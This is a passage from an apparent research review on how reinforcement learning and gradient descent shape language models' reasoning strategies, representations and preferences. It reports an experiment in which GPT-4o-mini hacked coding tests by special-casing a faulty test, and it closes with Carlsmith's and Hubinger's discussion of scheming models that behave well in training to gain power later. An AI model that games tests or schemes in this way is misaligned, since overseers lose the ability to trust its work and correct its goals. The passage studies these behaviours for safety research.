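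In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) observed this trade-off in models trained on about 40,000 maths problems. In one run, accuracy rose steadily, but after about 300 steps, pass@256 fell below its level before reinforcement learning. The table gives results on Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, and includes SELF, their proposed remedy.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after GRPO | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after GRPO | Pass@256 after SELF |
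|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8% | 24.0% | 70.7% | 65.1% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11.6% | 29.4% | 66.9% | 60.7% | 71.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.3% | 15.8% | 49.3% | 50.7% | 57.4% |

Nguyen and colleagues call the process winner-take-all. They attribute it partly to the probability factor in the update, which favours solutions the model already produces often. This factor can't fully explain the process, because a problem that the model always solves no longer produces a signal. For a problem with success rate p, the expected update to the correct answer's score is p(1 − p), which is small when p is close to either 0 or 1. Harder problems should therefore eventually be learned too.

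The other part is interference between problems. All problems share the same weights, so learning to solve one can make correct solutions to another less likely. Nguyen and colleagues tracked correct solutions that the original model had written, and found that their probabilities fell steadily during training. Pass@128 tended to fall more when interference was greater. By the time the easy problems stop producing a signal, the model may rarely solve the harder ones. In gradient starvation, by contrast, the difficult examples stay in the training data and keep producing a signal.

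The Qwen models reasoned about maths in either code or natural language. Natural language was initially more accurate on the training problems, so the reward favoured it, and the models increasingly used it everywhere. This included Minerva, where code had been more accurate, and performance fell on the problems that suited code.

Training often includes a penalty for departing from the original model, but the usual penalty, reverse KL divergence, does little to protect variety. If the original model uses two strategies equally often and training eliminates one, the reverse KL divergence is only ln 2, or about 0.69. Forward KL divergence would grow without limit as the second strategy's probability approached zero. SELF uses forward KL and trains only on problems where the model's single most likely answer is wrong. In *Echo Chamber*, however, strengthening the usual KL penalty preserved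 some natural-language answers and kept pass@64 stable, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Routing problems to strategies

Narrowing is not inevitable if different strategies suit different problems and the model can tell the problems apart. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested this with arithmetic modulo 11, using invented symbols for the numbers. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. Reasoning forwards suits the first kind of problem, and backwards the second.

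The researchers fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture of both to problems with two to five steps. They then trained these copies with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps.

| Solutions in fine-tuning | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after | After, finding the result | After, finding the start |
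|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% | 99.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% | 11.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 94.1% |

The model that had seen both strategies learned within about 40 steps to use the appropriate one for each problem. When 90 per cent of the problems suited forward reasoning, about 90 per cent of its answers used it. The model was choosing correctly between the strategies, but a count of its answers alone could suggest that training had amplified forward reasoning at the expense of backward reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that similar routing of problems to strategies might explain why reinforcement learning amplifies backtracking and other familiar reasoning patterns.

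The models with one strategy resemble the agent that never reaches the blueberry. On problems that did not suit their strategy, they scored about 11 per cent, close to the 9 per cent expected from guessing among 11 answers. They did not discover the other strategy through reinforcement learning, even though the same architecture learned it easily from examples.

Changes in the weights are also consistent with steady amplification. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, split the change in each weight matrix into components. Keeping only the strongest component, scaled up to the size of the full change, preserved about 99 per cent of the trained models' reasoning performance. This component also developed in a roughly straight line, so the researchers could forecast later versions from early checkpoints with an average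 error below 5 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning did not show this pattern. But a simple change in the weights could produce a new ability, so this result does not establish that training only amplifies old ones.

### Whether more training adds new abilities

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an unresolved debate over whether reinforcement learning teaches models new reasoning skills or makes them more efficient at using what they have already learned. Other work from 2026 provides evidence for both views.

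*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems for which a small Qwen model's most likely answer was correct only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved each problem at least once in 64 random attempts, and on average 23.5 per cent of its attempts succeeded. Most of the benefit of short training came from better formatting, which helped the model use abilities it already had. Longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning.

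The case that reinforcement learning creates new abilities is stronger when a model can use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the original model answered 77 at least once and the trained model answered 81, gaining five and losing one.

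Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the model could do, but the numbers are small. On 100 maths problems not used in training, the model gained three and lost three. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split five to one or more unevenly about 22 per cent of the time. A question that a model answers correctly in 1 per cent of attempts also has about an even chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts. Zhai and colleagues themselves attribute the improvement to greater use of strategies the original model already had.

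The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more convincing. A copy of the model fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same training questions could answer only 73 of the 100. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that this copy could not, and missed only one that the copy solved. Learning from its own attempts seems to have preserved or extended the model's abilities better than imitation did.

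New training problems can also help a model improve a strategy it already has. In the arithmetic experiment, the backward-only model's accuracy on problems that suited its strategy rose from 38.9 to 96.0 per cent after training on longer problems, but fell to 25.6 per cent after training on short ones. The models learned to solve longer chains of linked problems only if fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this result conflicts with another experiment, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it had learned separately. They also acknowledge evidence that continued training on challenging problems can produce new abilities. Their runs and those of Zhai and colleagues lasted at most 1,000 steps, so neither experiment tests the effects of much longer training.

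Outside guidance can supply solutions that a model's own attempts miss. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the limit of a model's ability. A teacher then provides guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning strengthens the new reasoning patterns that the guidance introduces. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models.

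### Reasoning that accompanies a rewarded answer

The reward usually depends only on the final answer, but the update changes the probability of every token in the response, including the reasoning. The policy-gradient formula applies approximately to a phrase as well as a whole strategy. If a phrase appears in 30 per cent of responses, and those responses succeed 60 per cent of the time compared with 50 per cent overall, the phrase's expected update is 0.3 × 0.1 = +0.03. The phrase may not have helped, because it could be more common on easier problems. If responses with the phrase succeed no more often than average, the expected update is zero, though chance can still strengthen the phrase in a particular run.

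*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner) showed that selecting only good answers can still strengthen unwanted behaviour. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of several test cases was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing a special exception for the faulty one, which counted as a hack. A system prompt encouraged the model to hack, and it did so 28 per cent of the time.

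The researchers sampled ten responses per problem, kept only honest solutions and checked them by hand. They then removed the prompt that encouraged hacking and fine-tuned the model on the remaining 146 examples. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before. When they left the prompt in place during fine-tuning, the hacking rate fell.

The likely reason is that the original prompt influenced the reasoning that accompanied the honest solutions. Half of the responses mentioned the tests, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them and 20 per cent identified one as wrong. Without the prompt, the model would presumably have reasoned this way less often, so fine-tuning taught it to pay more attention to passing tests. The fine-tuning was supervised, but selecting honest responses played a similar role to rewarding them.

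Another possibility is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. This seems to work best between closely related models, so Azarbal and colleagues tested for it by training other OpenAI models on the same data. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. Every model hacked more than it did after training with the original prompt left in, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation. A more direct test would be to train only on the answers, without the reasoning. The researchers agreed that this would be valuable but had not done it.

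Turner interprets the result as support for his view, associated with shard theory, that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that training on a line of reasoning makes similar reasoning more common. The gradient makes the same tokens more likely through whichever weight changes do so most readily, and those changes don't necessarily strengthen the computation that originally produced the tokens.

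The researchers also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. The experiment does not show that the habit is entrenched either, since further training on honest solutions might remove it. Azarbal has since described a way to use the effect to improve a model's behaviour. The model responds to a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and training then pairs that response with a more permissive prompt, so that the model behaves better even when nobody has asked it to.

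## Whether training makes a network's patterns consistent with one another

The fifth premise of the argument for entrenchment is that the loss does not reward agreement among patterns beyond the training data. Coherence is that agreement, and researchers test for at least three kinds of it:

- Consistent answers: the network's outputs do not contradict one another.
- One shared internal model: a single representation of the subject lies behind all the answers.
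- Stable preferences: the network's choices fit one ranking, however someone words or orders the options.

Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay $300 for one flight and $220 for another. To be consistent, it should also say that the traveller would pay $80 to exchange the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran checks like this on six language models and found large, persistent inconsistencies. (The models were judging a person's preferences, not expressing their own.)

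A network can give consistent answers without a shared internal model behind them, for example by memorising answers that agree with one another. It can also have an accurate internal model and still contradict itself if it uses the model badly.

### Two heuristics that never meet

Suppose an assistant learns to reply in French to questions in French, and in English to questions about contracts, because every contract in its training data was in English. A tiny model of this has the output

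ap + bq + cpq

where p is 1 for a question in French, q is 1 for a question about a contract, and both are otherwise 0. A positive output means a reply in French and a negative one a reply in English. The weight c matters only when both heuristics apply.

If half the training examples are French questions on other subjects and half are English questions about contracts, the loss is

¼(1 − a)² + ¼(1 + b)²

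Training brings a to 1, b to −1, and the loss to zero. The conflict between the heuristics adds nothing to the loss, and the weight c does not appear in it, so c keeps its starting value. If c starts at zero, a French question about a contract produces a tie. If c starts at a small random number, the language depends on chance.

Now suppose one training example in a thousand is a French question about a contract, and the right reply is in French. The weight c then rises towards 1, but takes about 700 units of time to get halfway. a and b get halfway in about 1.4 units when they start from zero.

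Varied data therefore resolve conflicts between two heuristics much faster than conflicts that arise only when several apply at once. If each heuristic applies to 1 per cent of examples, independently of the others, a given pair will apply together in one example in 10,000 on average, and a given group of five in one in ten billion.

### Why sharing can pay

Patterns can also agree because they share weights. Suppose a network needs the same computation in 16 contexts, and in each one the product of two weights must equal 1. If each context has its own two weights, the lowest possible sum of squared weights is 32. If all the contexts share one of the two weights, the shared weight can be 2 and the 16 unshared weights can be 0.5 each, which gives a sum of 8. Weight decay therefore favours sharing, for the same reason that it favours efficient circuits in grokking.

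Sharing also speeds up learning, even without weight decay. If the contexts are equally common and all the weights start small, separate copies grow at a rate of 1/16 per unit of time and the shared version at 1/4, because the shared weight receives a gradient from every context. In this case the myopic update rule itself favours coherence, but only if a single computation suits all 16 contexts and can start to grow early. If separate heuristics develop first and remove most of the error, little gradient remains to train a shared replacement.

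### Arithmetic by a bag of heuristics

Subtraction seems well suited to shared machinery, since one procedure works for every pair of numbers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for such a procedure in four language models, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of individual components with activity from another prompt and measured how much the answer changed. For each operation, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) per layer in the middle and later layers were enough to explain most of the models' performance.

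Most of these neurons responded to simple numerical patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of all the numbers in that range. Together, such rules can produce an exact answer even though none of them performs the subtraction. For example, if one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers from 140 to 160, only 158 is raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

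Researchers could sort 91 per cent of the important neurons into types of heuristic. Disabling one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on the prompts it should affect, and by less on other prompts.

The heuristics appeared early and lasted. Nikankin and colleagues examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest at which the model did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. At each checkpoint, the neurons that also belonged to the final set supplied on average 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution to accuracy. They found no sign that the heuristics had displaced a different mechanism, and suggest that models may overfit to simple early strategies.

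The heuristics persisted, but the same networks may not have been able to represent anything better. These models read a number such as 226 as a single token, so they can't readily use the column-by-column method that children learn. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found something closer to a single algorithm. It reports that three language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add two numbers by combining their helices into the helix for the sum. The method resembles the rotation circuit that Nanda and colleagues found in networks trained on modular addition. At some layers, a description with nine parameters fitted the network's activity better than its 27 strongest principal components.

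The two accounts may partly describe the same mechanism at different scales. A neuron that responds to one position on a circle of ten numbers would look like a heuristic for results ending in a particular digit. Nikankin and colleagues had argued that the circular features described in earlier work are only one part of the mechanism. In any case, listing what single neurons respond to cannot establish that a network lacks a shared representation.

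### Looking for a map of Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested whether transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan had learned the street map. The most accurate one chose a legal turn 99 per cent of the time. But the map the researchers reconstructed from the transformers' routes contained streets with physically impossible orientations. They concluded that the transformers' world model was incoherent.

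Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map of the city inside the most accurate of these models. They could detect 99.6 per cent of the city's intersections from the model's internal activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy. The model also used this information. When they changed its internal position to an intersection next to the destination, its next move reached the destination in at least one test for 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test. The streets were a little less clear. For 76.6 per cent of them, activating one intersection's feature and supplying a move activated the correct next intersection most strongly.

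The bad routes came mainly from errors in the model's internal record of its position. In training, a typical trip started nine moves from its destination, but in the test the median distance was 32 moves. The signal for the current intersection weakened far from the destination and late in a long trip. Because the model stored thousands of intersections in superposition, the signal for the wrong one could then become active and lead to an illegal turn. In one common type of failure, strengthening the correct signal reduced the probability of an illegal move by 56 per cent, and removing the interference from other intersections reduced it by 80 per cent.

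One of the original tests compared pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs, and the model failed the test on 94 of them. In all 146, the model's internal activity represented both routes as ending at the correct intersection. The network gave inconsistent answers even though it had one shared map, so inconsistent answers are weak evidence that a network lacks one.

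This network had trained on random walks, which probably reached each intersection by many different routes. Such variety makes separate heuristics apply to the same case. The network's representations of legal moves and of the direction to the destination also matured before it could localise precisely.

### Orbits and board games

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for a shared model differently, by giving a trained network a new task and examining how it generalised. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet.

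If the network had learned Newton's law, its predictions should have followed that law, in which force falls with the square of distance. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions, and applied it to five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them correct. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

which contains a mass but no distance. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

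The comparison somewhat favored that second model, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit and the transformer probably could not have worked it out from positions. The transformer could still have learned how force depends on distance, but it apparently did not apply this. Predicting an orbit doesn't require forces, since Kepler described orbits accurately with ellipses before Newton explained them, so the loss did little to favor Newton's account.

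Vafa and colleagues also trained five kinds of network on the board game Othello. They gave every board position a random label, fine-tuned each network on a small sample, and tested whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the trained transformer scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708. The other four improved with training, to between 0.56 and 0.68.

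The networks tended to confuse boards that allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to predict the whole board, it often made mistakes, but the legal moves on the predicted board frequently matched those on the real one. The loss helps explain this, because predicting the next move requires knowing only which moves are legal. The rest of the board still matters somewhat, because two boards that allow the same moves now will often allow different ones later, and ordinary training also adjusts the network's computation at earlier points in the game to improve later predictions.

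The taxi model also placed intersections with the same legal moves close together in its representation, but it still distinguished them. So this grouping does not by itself mean that a network has no map. Vafa and colleagues measured how networks adapt to new tasks, but a network may contain information that it still does not use after a small amount of fine-tuning.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

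In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks with effectively identical outputs. Each took the coordinates of a pixel and returned its colour, so running it on every pixel drew a picture. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing favourites from 15 pictures. The program then varied the networks behind those favourites to produce the next 15. One line of breeding led to a roughly symmetrical skull. For the second network, the researchers gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it with SGD to draw that skull.

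The networks were very different inside. In the bred network, symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the mouth and eyes. Changing one weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the network trained with SGD, the two halves of the picture did not become symmetrical until the final layer, and changing a weight distorted it.

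Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle what could be one concept, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. They hypothesise that networks trained for a fixed objective tend to develop such a representation, and that it may make further learning harder.

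The training loss covered every pixel, so the two halves of the skull could not end up mismatched. Whether the halves share weights matters when training continues. If one weight sets the width of both eyes, correcting the left eye also corrects the right, but if each eye has its own weight, the right eye stays wrong until the data include it.

The researchers also looked at the principal components of the SGD network's activity and moved its weights in random directions, because the network might be just as well organised along directions that do not line up with single neurons. Its picture still broke up, while the bred skull continued to vary in meaningful ways.

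The comparison gives weaker evidence about the cause, because the networks differ in more than the update rule. The bred network grew from a smaller one, had no fixed target and depended on human choices. Visitors may have preferred pictures whose offspring were also appealing, which would have selected quite directly for good organisation. Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary methods with a single fixed target to produce fractured representations too, and think that SGD used in a more open-ended way might produce fewer. The study also compares finished networks, so it does not establish that early fragments prevented a better organisation from forming.

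The evidence from images covers only a few examples, and the evidence from language models is even more limited. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but gave the wrong total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such inconsistencies become subtle or disappear in larger models. They point out that this could happen without any improvement in the model's internal structure, because a patchwork of separate patterns that covers every case also gives the right answers.

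### Preferences that fit a ranking

The main evidence that coherence increases with scale concerns preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then fitted a utility model, which gives each outcome x an average value μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

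Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution. If x is worth 1 more than y on average and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

Larger models had more definite preferences, and their choices fitted the utility model better. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If every choice were a coin toss, a quarter of all groups of three options would form a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent did.

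Developers are unlikely to have trained these models on most of the 124,750 possible pairs. The result is therefore good evidence that coherence can arise where the loss does not directly require it, and it counts against a strong version of the fifth premise. A plausible explanation is that a model that has learned to represent how good an outcome is for people can use the same representation in thousands of comparisons.

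Tests of more recent models partly confirm this. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average across seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. But the paper is about a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scored models from 0.957 to a perfect 1 on transitivity (the absence of cycles). The models did worst on a different condition, that adding an irrelevant option should not change the choice between the others.

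A model can have a low rate of cycles without having one stable ranking. Suppose a model follows the ranking A, B, C in 55 per cent of its answers, C, A, B in 25 per cent and B, C, A in 20 per cent. It prefers A to B 80 per cent of the time, B to C 75 per cent and A to C 55 per cent. The majority choices contain no cycle, and the single ranking A, B, C predicts all three. But if the model had one ranking and applied it with random noise, it would have to choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time, because the gap between A and C is larger than either of the others.

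*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this stronger condition and found significant violations for every model and dataset. A single ranking with independent random noise could not explain them. If different contexts activated different patterns, one would expect roughly a mixture of rankings, but the result does not identify such patterns inside the models.

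Averaging can also hide inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always chose the first option would appear indifferent. Pooling is a sensible way to estimate an underlying preference, but in a real decision the model usually sees the options in only one order. In 8 of 30 comparisons in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), changing only the order of presentation changed whether a model passed one test of transitivity. GPT-5.2, the most stable of five models, kept the same moral ranking in three of six comparisons, DeepSeek in one, and the other three models in none.

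Preferences about time seem to be even less stable. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave Qwen3 models a standard questionnaire about smaller rewards soon and larger ones later, then searched for the point where their choices switched. It reports an extreme and inconsistent bias towards the present. How consistently a model ranks outcomes thus depends on the subject and the test.

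### Narrow values and broader ones

AI safety researchers disagree about whether a trained agent's values, meaning patterns that steer its decisions towards some outcome, would remain a patchwork. Shard theory, a research programme that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started, holds that values form from the computations that reinforcement learning strengthened. Each "shard" influences decisions in situations like those that produced it. An agent rewarded for collecting coins in mazes and for helping people in offices might develop a value for each. If it then met someone who needed help beside a pile of coins, neither reward history would determine what it did.

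Shard theory predicts that an agent's final values depend heavily on its early rewards, and that the agent need not come to value reward itself. Turner has reported evidence of several situation-dependent values in a small network that navigates mazes, which supports the idea that such patterns exist. The claim about early rewards is harder to test, partly because the theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network.

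Critics reply that more general policies will replace narrower ones over time because they earn more reward. If each of a thousand narrow goals had a 90 per cent chance of matching the reward on any given type of task, only about five would match it on all of 50 independent types. An agent that directly pursued whatever earned reward would match it on all 50.

This argument works well against a single narrow goal, but less well against a patchwork of goals, because an agent with a different goal for each type of task could also match the reward on all 50. The critics need a further reason to rule out the patchwork, such as a steady supply of new tasks or an efficiency gain from sharing machinery across tasks.

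The dispute is largely about what a greedy search can find. Critics argue that if one policy has a lower loss than another, that is a strong reason to expect gradient descent to reach it, even though the search is imperfect. For example, language models seem to learn something about the meanings of words, although cruder associations between words would have been easier to learn first. Turner replies that explaining why a policy would score well does not explain how training reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet reproduction is not generally people's overriding goal. He also notes that pretraining data always supply the correct next word, whereas reinforcement learning does not supply a correct answer.

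Earlier experiments partly support each side. In grokking, a later pattern replaces an earlier one, as the critics expect, whereas Dong's language models failed to develop induction in time once their attention heads had specialised. Neither case involved values, so applying these findings about circuits to values is still reasoning by analogy.

Richard Ngo has proposed a middle position called value systematization, in which an agent starts with narrow values and later comes to treat several of them as instances of a broader one. Someone who cares about keeping promises, comforting friends and giving to charity might come to see all three as ways of improving people's lives. The broader value then applies to new situations and can override the narrow ones, so the person might break a promise when doing so would help people more. On this view, early values can shape the final ones without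 surviving in their original form. Ngo criticises shard theory for explaining too little of this process, in which simple heuristics combine into something more like an agent.

Preferences become more coherent with scale, as one would expect if values merged, but Mazeika and colleagues compared different finished models. A more direct test would follow one model through training and check whether separate values came to depend on a shared computation.

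### Reasoning with and without path dependence

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, considers high and low path dependence separately. Carlsmith draws a similar distinction in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models might behave well in training to gain power later. If training strongly favours one kind of model and can always find a route to it, the order in which goals form does not matter. Scheming takes extra reasoning, so training that strongly favours fast computation would gradually remove it, even if it formed first. Carlsmith thinks a schemer's goals can be simpler, so training that strongly favours simple goals might instead encourage scheming.

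If the order does matter, the next question is which goals form first and what happens to them afterwards. An early goal might earn high reward in training even though the developers did not intend it. Once the model understood its situation, it might behave well to protect that goal, which would be active protection rather than passive entrenchment.

Carlsmith also discusses a possible late change of goal, using an example from Hubinger. A model cares about collecting gold coins during the current training episode, and SGD turns it into one that cares about gold coins over all time. Removing the time limit is simple to describe, but SGD can do it only if small steps towards it increase the reward. Caring about coins for slightly longer may bring no benefit until the model can also plan a deception, just as some parts of a computation are useful only together. Carlsmith considers this a relatively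 strong objection, but he does not rule out that a network with very many weights could offer a gradual route.
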